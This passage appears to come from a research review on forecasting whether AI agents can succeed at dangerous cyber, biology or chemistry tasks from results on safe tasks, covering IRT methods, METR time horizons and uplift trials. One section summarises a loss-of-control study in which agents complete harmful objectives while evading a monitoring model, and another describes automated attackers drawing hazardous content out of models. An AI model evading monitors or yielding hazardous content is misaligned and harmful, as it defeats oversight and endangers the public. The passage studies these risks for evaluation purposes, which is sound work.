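If a model has an ability of 1, its scaffold adds 0.5 and the task's difficulty b is 2, the chance of success is σ(−0.5), or 38%. A scaffold that adds 1.5 would raise the chance to 62%.

Splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part lets evaluators forecast results for combinations they have never run. Ge and colleagues tested this on agents whose model and scaffold each appeared in the data, but never together. AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 for a forecast that gives every agent the task's average success rate. This could help safety work, since someone planning harm may use a different scaffold from the evaluators. But the method needs results for that scaffold with some other model, and they warn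 that ability may stop being the sum of the two parts as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

To forecast performance on new tasks, they predict each task's difficulty from a weighted sum of its features, as Fischer did. A language model grades each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check the result. The model is given the project's existing code, the tests and a correct solution along with the question, whereas ADeLe's annotator is given only the question.

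The table gives the AUROC on tasks left out of the fitting. The fitting included the other tasks in the same benchmark, so this test resembles ADeLe's test on random items.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Features from the task description | Features from all sources | Difficulties from actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
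| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper limit for the forecasts, because it uses difficulties estimated from agents' results on the same tasks. Even with every source, the forecasts close only about a third of the gap between the agent's average and this limit, except on SWE-bench Verified, where they close a little over half.

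The result for GSO is the most worrying for dangerous tasks. With only the task description, the forecasts were no better than predicting the agent's average success rate. Most of the improvement came from reading the solution, since AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.728 when Ge and colleagues left it out. This is presumably because a request to make a program faster doesn't show how hard the necessary change is. On the other three benchmarks, leaving out the solution made almost no difference as long as the annotator still had the code and the tests.

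A dangerous task may have no solution or test for an annotator to read. Perhaps nobody has done the task, and if somebody has, writing down the solution could create the hazard that evaluators want to avoid. Evaluators could ask a specialist to judge what a solution would involve, but Ge and colleagues didn't test such judgements.

Ge and colleagues also fitted the method on three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth. AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, against 0.57 for a forecast based on the model's average, and 0.74 against 0.64 on GSO. The ceiling was 0.91 for both. They call these predictions a coarse first estimate. Even SWE-bench Pro was fairly familiar, because its tasks have much the same format as those in SWE-bench Verified, which was used for fitting.

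AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so these scores also don't measure whether the method estimated the new benchmark's overall difficulty correctly. If the method set every difficulty 2 units too high, it would forecast a 12% chance of success on a task where the agent's true chance was 50%, and AUROC would be the same.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Pooling the results of many agents can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and a weak one solves 20%. An assessor that forecasts 0.8 for every attempt by the strong agent and 0.2 for every attempt by the weak one gets an AUROC of 0.80, even though it has no information about the tasks. The score is high because the strong agent produced most of the successes and the weak one most of the failures.

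Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same effect in real data. They collected results from 497 agents, each combining one of 216 models with one of 90 scaffolds, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, web navigation, office work and cybersecurity. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.72. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.81, even though that average cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

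For this reason, the coding forecasts in the table above should be compared with the agent's average, not with 0.5. ADeLe's scores don't have this problem, because Zhou and colleagues fitted and scored a separate assessor for each model. But differences in difficulty between benchmarks do raise ADeLe's scores, so its 0.75 on held-out benchmarks is not directly comparable with the 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro.

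Krsteski and Meyer therefore ask the harder question of how well features can predict the order of difficulty of the tasks within a benchmark. They use the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

Their features come from descriptions of the task, the environment and the actions open to the agent, so no agent has to attempt the new task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about the task. Smaller language models then process this text, and the researchers record the entropy, or uncertainty, of their predictions for each next word. The full set of features also includes embeddings of the reasoning, facts about the benchmark and the structure of the descriptions.

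| Features | Correlation on new tasks from familiar benchmarks | Correlation on a held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are weak, particularly on held-out benchmarks. In a separate comparison of fitting methods, linear regression did best on held-out benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.30. Given two tasks from a held-out benchmark, it picked the harder one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On familiar benchmarks, it was right 68% of the time. Its correlation varied widely between held-out benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so it was probably close to zero on some.

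Random forests, the method behind ADeLe's main assessor, performed best on familiar benchmarks but worst on new ones, where their correlation was only 0.13. A flexible method like this can learn more from the familiar benchmarks, but much of what it learns is apparently specific to them.

One of the 17 benchmarks is CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Krsteski and Meyer report only averages over all the benchmarks, so their study does not show whether cybersecurity tasks are easier or harder to forecast than the rest. They also measure each task's difficulty relative to the other tasks in the same benchmark. Even perfect forecasts of relative difficulty would not show whether agents solve most of a new benchmark or almost none.

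#### Faulty tasks

Some of the forecast errors come from faults in the benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

Agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one task that lacked necessary information. Its features predicted average difficulty for the benchmark, but it was about 1.4 standard deviations harder. Another task was easier for agents than predicted, and the audit had cited it as an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the answer in training. These two tasks are only illustrations, and Krsteski and Meyer chose them because the audit had already flagged them.

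Faulty tests could bias forecasts for dangerous tasks. An assessor fitted to these results learns to predict failure on tasks that an agent may have done correctly. Outside a benchmark, an attack succeeds or fails regardless of how somebody wrote a test, so the forecast would underestimate the agent. Contamination has the opposite effect, and the size of both effects is unknown.

### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

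Running agents is slow and expensive, so Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict how well a model would do as an agent from its answers to ordinary questions that need only a single response. A safety forecast similarly needs to predict performance on long practical tasks from cheap, harmless questions.

Song and colleagues took 14 models, 19 question benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. Two of the agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and a version of it with images. The other two were SWT-Bench, in which agents write software tests, and GAIA, in which they answer questions that require browsing the web and using tools. Every model used the same scaffold. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 questions on which the models' results best tracked their agent scores, then fitted a regression. They held out each model in turn, selected the questions and fitted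 the regression using the other 13, and predicted the held-out model's score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

This cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. It looks very useful for a developer deciding which of several models to test in full.

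The small errors are less impressive than they look, because the models had similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61. With that correlation, the average error could be as low as 2.1 points only if the scores were close together. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, predicting that each model would score the average of the other 13 would have given an average error of less than 3 points. Song and colleagues compare their method with running agents on a random part of the benchmark, which is a fair test of cost, but they don't report how well predicting the average would have done.

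SWE-bench Verified involves no images, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict performance on it test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the best models most sharply, while most of the models can already handle the planning and coding questions. The selected questions therefore reflect a model's general strength rather than the skills needed to repair software. The prediction could be far too high for a new model with excellent vision and poor coding skills, and far too low for one trained narrowly on code. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used.

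PACE cannot forecast a dangerous task in its present form. Researchers need some models' scores on the target to select the questions, and no model has a score on a task that nobody can run. PACE also predicts only a model's average score on a benchmark, which is a poor forecast for a single task. However, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it could help evaluators decide which models to test first on a slow or costly proxy task.

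### Human time as the only demand

METR, a research non-profit, rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The time horizons it publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are among the most widely cited measurements of AI progress.

The version of the test METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between about a second and more than 20 hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically times about four software engineers on a task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually eight times each.

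METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two. In the notation used for item response theory above, it is

P = σ(a(log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time and h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. This is the two-parameter model with log t in place of the difficulty and log h in place of the ability. Because people can estimate t for a task that no model has attempted, the formula gives a forecast for new tasks.

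For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope a of 1, using natural logarithms, has an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

#### Does difficulty rise steadily with time?

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 26 models. They let every task have its own difficulty, as in item response theory, and estimated how that difficulty changed with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their forecasts on held-out data improved when they allowed for the flat stretch.

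METR ran a stricter check by leaving out each of the roughly 80 families of related tasks in turn and forecasting a model's results on that family. The forecasts were best when all the models shared the same slope instead of each having its own. METR used this check to compare different curves, so it doesn't show how much adding human time improves a forecast based only on a model's average success rate. All the families also come from the same collection of mostly software tasks, so this is a weaker test than leaving out a whole field.

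A model can be unreliable across a wide range of task lengths. In March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. By this estimate, its chance of success was between 50% and 80% on tasks of roughly one to 12 hours. The range is this wide partly because the model sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two.

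#### Tasks too long to time

Human time has an advantage for dangerous tasks because a specialist could estimate it from a description. METR already uses expert estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks, which had no valid measured time because nobody had attempted them or too few people had succeeded.

METR checked such estimates against successful timed attempts at the same tasks, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time. For the model with the one-hour horizon, a fourfold error can turn a true 50% chance into a forecast of 20% or 80%. METR also thinks that estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high. It thinks correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

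Even this check covers only tasks that somebody managed to finish. Estimates for much longer tasks could be considerably worse, and the people who make them get no feedback. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results and extended the test to this range. The added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The extension was necessary because the older collection had no task longer than 30 hours and the best models were solving most of it. But it also makes the time horizons of frontier models depend more on estimates that nobody has checked by timing people on the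 tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. They would move by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend can therefore be sound even if a particular model's horizon is off by a factor of two, but a forecast for a dangerous task depends on the horizon.

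#### Tasks that require judgement

The update also included open-ended work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

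The likely explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success, works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

A forecast based on time alone would miss this difference. If two tasks each take a person 20 hours, the formula gives them the same chance of success, even if the agent can run a test every few minutes in one and gets no useful feedback in the other. For a dangerous task without useful feedback, a horizon measured on coding tasks would probably overestimate the model's chance of success, which is less harmful than underestimating it. But the results on judgement come from a small number of tasks, and a weakness that depends on training could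 disappear once developers find a way to train for it. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### One dimension or many?

ADeLe's volume dimension measures nearly the same thing as the human time that METR uses, but it is only one of ADeLe's 18 dimensions. The evidence suggests that human time is important for predicting whether agents succeed, but not enough on its own.

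When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a handful of research-engineering tasks in which an agent has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these tasks, which the earlier Opus 4.5 had never managed. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation in general. A model like this has a longer horizon for optimisation than for other work, so its published figure depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

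Human time also predicts difficulty for agents less well across a more varied set of tasks. Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of only about 0.42 between the two, using the 1,676 of their tasks with a recorded human time. Nguyen and Fithian found a much closer relationship in METR's collection, apart from the flat stretch. The 1,676 tasks come from several benchmarks that record time in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

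Adding dimensions does not automatically solve the problem. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used records of agents' attempts at METR's tasks to test several explanations for why agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which the post attributes mainly to limitations of the method and the data. Simple, objective properties of a task may not capture what makes it hard for an agent.

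Extra inputs can make forecasts worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Ge and colleagues added embeddings to their 15 graded features, AUROC on the held-out benchmarks fell from 0.70 to 0.67 for SWE-bench Pro and from 0.74 to 0.72 for GSO. The 15 features alone beat the model's average by more than 0.1 on both. Similarly, in ADeLe, six dimensions ranked questions from new benchmarks nearly as well as all 19 inputs. A short list of meaningful demands, including how long the task takes a human, currently looks like the best choice for forecasting whether agents will succeed.

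None of these studies compares human time with a full demand profile on the same agent tasks. METR already has most of the data needed to do this. Raters would score its tasks on the 18 rubrics, and researchers would then forecast performance on each left-out task family using human time alone, the demands alone, and both together. The rubrics would probably need additions first, because an agent has to notice its own mistakes, recover from them and keep track of a plan for hours, and no ADeLe scale was designed to measure these demands over a long task.

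## Has any forecast been checked in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry?

Nobody appears to have published a decisive test of these forecasts, either with rubrics or with item response theory. In such a test, researchers would fit an assessor to a model's results on safe tasks only and use it to forecast the model's success on tasks from a dangerous field. They would then run those tasks in a contained setting and see how often the forecasts were right.

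Evaluators in these fields mostly test models directly instead of forecasting their performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs models on hacking challenges and simulated attacks, as in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles scores from about fifteen sets of such tests, several of them from developers' own safety documents. Cybersecurity therefore already has many of the results that could be used to check a forecast, but it lacks forecasts. Krsteski and Meyer come close to checking one with their held-out benchmarks, but they report no separate result for cybersecurity.

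The published work checks parts of the problem instead.

### Scales built from security tasks

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to agents' results on 250 software-security tasks. The strongest agent's estimated chance of success is below 50% on 66 of the tasks. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave between 48 and 78 such tasks. Each task's difficulty is estimated from the agents' own attempts, so these results aren't forecasts for new tasks.

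*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applies METR's time-horizon method to security tasks, using estimated human times. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which converts benchmark scores into estimates of risk, warns that a model able to solve a task that takes a human 40 minutes won't necessarily solve every shorter one. Analysts still need to rank the tasks for this conversion, because developers often publish only a total score and analysts have to guess which tasks the model solved.

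The safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed don't measure dangerous ability either, since those with harmful requests generally reward refusals.

### Does hazardous knowledge predict the rest?

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models at three stages of attempted misuse in biology and chemistry. They call the stages knowledge, defence and harm, and measure each with a separate procedure.

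The knowledge pipeline uses item response theory on 3,773 multiple-choice questions. The formula is the three-parameter model with the discrimination fixed at 1 and the guessing floor at 0.25. Jin and colleagues calculate an item's difficulty from p, the share of the 12 models that answered it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

A question that nine of the 12 models answered correctly has a difficulty of −0.69, and one that six answered correctly has a difficulty of 0.69. If three or fewer answered correctly, the models did no better than guessing and the formula has no valid result. Jin and colleagues give all these questions the same very high difficulty, so the scale can't distinguish between the hardest questions.

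In the defence pipeline, an automated attacker tries to draw hazardous content out of the model in each of 298 scenarios, over five rounds of conversation. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores from 0 to 100 how well the model resisted. In the harm pipeline, the model gets 200 open questions. The judge scores the answers in which the model complied, giving more points to content that is more complete and easier to put into practice. The severity score is the average of these scores.

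| Comparison across the 12 models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be significant even without the correction. The study is too small to show whether knowledge predicts the other two scores.

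A weak link between knowledge and defence would not be evidence against ability forecasts, because defence is a propensity. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge, but Opus 4 scored 30 points higher on defence. Much of that gap seems to come from a filter between the model and the user, since 68% of Opus 4's replies came back empty, and each empty reply counts as a successful defence. Opus 4 scored 69 on the 76 scenarios where every reply got through, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 60 on the full set.

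Severity is closer to an ability, since it describes what a model produces once it complies. But all 12 models have severity scores between 69 and 78, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which answered 44% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 80% for the best model. These two models are unlikely to write almost equally useful answers. More probably, the judge gives similar scores to usable answers and answers that only look usable. When three specialists scored 50 of the answers, their marks were 18 points lower on average than the judge's, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. Knowledge could therefore predict the real quality of the answers quite well without this test detecting it.

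#### From ordinary science to hazardous science

A more encouraging side result of FUSE is that scores on mostly ordinary questions gave a good idea of which models knew more about hazards. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern a specific hazard, and the rest cover prerequisite science. When Jin and colleagues scored the models on the 304 hazard questions alone, the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking on the full set, and the average model's accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points.

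This result is only limited evidence that success at a dangerous task can be forecast. The 304 questions are multiple-choice, like the others, and 265 of them are about chemistry, so the result provides little evidence about biology. It also compares whole models, whereas an assessor has to forecast success on a particular item. But the case for forecasting from safe tasks would be much weaker if knowledge of ordinary science had not tracked hazardous knowledge even here.

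Jin and colleagues also ran a small cybersecurity pilot with three models. All three answered more than 98% of the knowledge questions correctly, while their defence scores ranged from 32 to 61. Because the knowledge scores were all so close to the maximum, the pilot couldn't have shown a relationship between knowledge and defence scores.

### Predicting a failure from its parts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond effective human control, from tests of its components. They argue that it requires a motive at odds with what people intend, the capability to act on that motive and the ability to evade monitoring. Because all three are necessary, they multiply a model's scores for each. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.096, and a zero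 on any component makes the result zero.

The study used 29 tests to measure 13 aspects of the three factors. To check the scores, it put 13 models through 20 longer scenarios in contained simulations, with 20 versions of each. A run counted as a failure of control if the agent completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. This is strong, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the scores account for about a third of the variation in how often a given model fails in a given scenario. Forecasting the result of one dangerous task is more like predicting a model's failure rate in a single scenario than predicting its average failure rate.

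A strength of the design is that the component tests are separate from the scenarios. It is the nearest published equivalent of measuring abilities first and then checking the forecast on a longer, more dangerous task. But the scores aren't probabilities, and the highest for any model was 0.17, while Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the runs. An evaluator could use the scores to decide which models to examine first, but would need to calibrate them before telling a regulator how likely a failure is.

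The scores also mix ability with propensity. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Mixing the two is appropriate for predicting behaviour, but it means the 0.84 isn't evidence about forecasts of ability alone. In at least one published example, the agent is instructed to carry out the harmful act and hide it, so a failure there partly measures obedience.

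In the tests of capability, scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats were all between 0.58 and 0.74, but scores for autonomy and cyber capability varied much more. Huang and colleagues explain that the tests for those threats depend mainly on knowledge, which most large models have picked up in training, while autonomy and cyber tasks require carrying out many steps reliably. If they are right, a test of hazardous knowledge will barely distinguish today's strongest models, even where their practical abilities differ a lot.

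### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made numerical forecasts about hazardous chemistry and biology and checked them. They used a small set of queries to predict the worst result in a large set of the same kind, which is a different problem from predicting success at tasks that cannot be tested. Such forecasts are useful because a developer may test a model on a thousand queries and find nothing alarming, then release it to people who send it billions.

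Jones and colleagues start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it contains the harmful content. A query with a 0.1% chance will usually look safe if a tester tries it once. They found that the highest elicitation probability among the queries, p, grows as the number of queries rises, with each tenfold increase in queries multiplying ln p by roughly the same factor.

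Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, so ten times as many queries multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives −3.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 5%, and −2.0 for 100,000, about 13%. In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the small set instead of to two points.

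They tested this on queries about ten chemicals and nine biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The errors leaned in the safer direction, with the method underestimating the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution underestimated it in 72%.

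These forecasts work because the small and large sets of queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state that they didn't study a change in the kind of query, and moving from safe tasks to dangerous ones is such a change. Most of their experiments also measured how likely a model was to write one particular harmful text. That likelihood depends heavily on whether the model refuses, and it doesn't show whether anyone could use the text to complete a task.

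The two kinds of forecast could complement each other. A demand-based forecast estimates whether a model can do a task at all, and Jones and colleagues' method estimates how often its safeguards will fail once very many people ask.

### A laboratory trial

In biology, experts made a forecast that a later laboratory trial showed to be far too high. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. All of them had the internet, and a random half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

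The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the shares.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
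| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 27% forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI models would finish, but only four did. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. In the other group, the forecast implied that nine people would finish and five did, a difference that chance could explain.

The trial is less informative about the gain from AI. The forecasters expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's estimate was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it doesn't rule out the predicted gain. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were useless.

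#### High scores on questions, little effect at the bench

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly because they scored highly on biology benchmarks, in areas where frontier models had begun to outperform experts. Claude Opus 4, which participants could use from the first day, later answered 78% of FUSE's biology questions correctly. Anyone forecasting the trial from such scores would have expected more people to finish.

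AI helps novices with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The exception was a test of long written answers, on which novices with and without access did about equally well.

Several factors could explain the gap between results on the computer and results in the laboratory. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image. On the task of assembling DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos demonstrate manual techniques.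 Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so low use alone doesn't explain the result.

The trial also shows how hard it is to judge difficulty from a description. The tasks were harder than specialist advice and a pilot had suggested, particularly assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Growing cells was easier than expected. Specialists had thought it depended on skills usually learned from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Raters who fill in a demand profile for a laboratory procedure could likewise overestimate some demands and underestimate others, and these errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

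Pass-or-fail scoring missed some of the effect. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. So a forecast of final success could be right even while the models were already helping people get further, and a slightly better model might then suddenly raise the completion rate.

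Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result surprised many experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's answers. Years of benchmark scores had not had this effect. But the trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

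### Cyber ability ahead of the trend

In cybersecurity, a forecast from past progress would have underestimated two recent models, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

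Epoch AI made this comparison after the models' release, so it measures how far a trend would have fallen short and doesn't score anyone's prediction. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) published a dated prediction. It used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict the model's benchmark scores. It forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would reach 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with a simple scaffold and 66% with a well-optimised one.

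By April, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score. The forecast was for three months earlier, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because their method didn't account for models that use more computing power while working on a task.

Estimates of the trend itself have also changed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By the time of IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the UK government's estimate for cyber capabilities was four months. Over two years, a quantity grows eightfold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second, so a forecaster who uses the wrong doubling time will soon misjudge which tasks models can do.

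#### An outcome that is hard to measure

The seven-month lead applies mainly to exploitation, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is much less sure about progress in finding flaws. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported a much larger number of serious flaws than before, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

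If the number of flaws found depends on both the model and the money spent, researchers can't use it to check a forecast of the model's ability unless they hold the budget constant.

The budget affects ordinary tests in the same way. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that most evaluations limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Forecasts based on an ability profile measured under a low limit would therefore be too low for a well-funded attacker. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's finding that, without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon reliably, because the tests would contain too few tasks that the models fail.

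#### Would a demand-based forecast have done better?

Evaluators can use a trend to predict how capable the next model will be before anyone has seen it. They make a demand-based forecast later, once they can run the model on safe tasks. That forecast can still be accurate for an unexpectedly strong model if the extra strength also shows up on those tasks.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks in UK AISI's testing, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI suggested that skill at attacking computer systems may be emerging as a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working autonomously. Evaluators can measure all three without giving a model any dangerous task. If the suggestion is right, Mythos Preview's results on ordinary software work should have given some warning of its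 skill at exploitation. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, although the benchmark scores needed for it may already exist.

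## What must hold for a forecast to carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones?

Without a decisive test on dangerous tasks, the case for these forecasts rests on an argument about what makes tasks hard.

### The case for carry-over

The difficulty of a task depends on what it requires of whoever attempts it, which is separate from the harm it causes. For example, a program that encrypts every file on a computer is about equally hard to write whether it will be used for backups or extortion. If success depends only on how a model's abilities compare with a task's demands, an evaluator who knows both can forecast the result without considering whether the task is dangerous.

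The ADeLe Team holds that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of foundational capabilities, which humans, animals and machines have to varying degrees. On this view, a model that reasons logically on safe questions should also do so about a dangerous experiment, because both tasks draw on the same capability.

Knowledge is less obviously general, since a model could know a lot of chemistry and nothing about weapons. But *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes a way to control hazardous knowledge in language models, points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, which is why keyword filters have trouble separating them. A model that has learned the ordinary science has therefore probably learned much of what the hazardous part depends on. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that models rank almost the same on hazard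 questions as on a mostly ordinary set.

Forecasts based on a task's demands lost less accuracy on held-out benchmarks than forecasts based on a question's text. This also supports using demands to forecast performance on dangerous tasks, provided those tasks differ from safe ones mainly in subject and purpose.

This argument is good enough to make the forecasts worth trying, but it depends on several conditions. The safe data must include similar combinations of demands, and the scales must reach high enough and cover every demand that matters. The model's knowledge of the dangerous subject must also be in line with its knowledge of the surrounding field, and evaluators must have a sound way to get from single steps to a whole task. Any of these conditions can fail, and the resulting errors can make a forecast too high or too low.

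### Combinations of demands missing from the data

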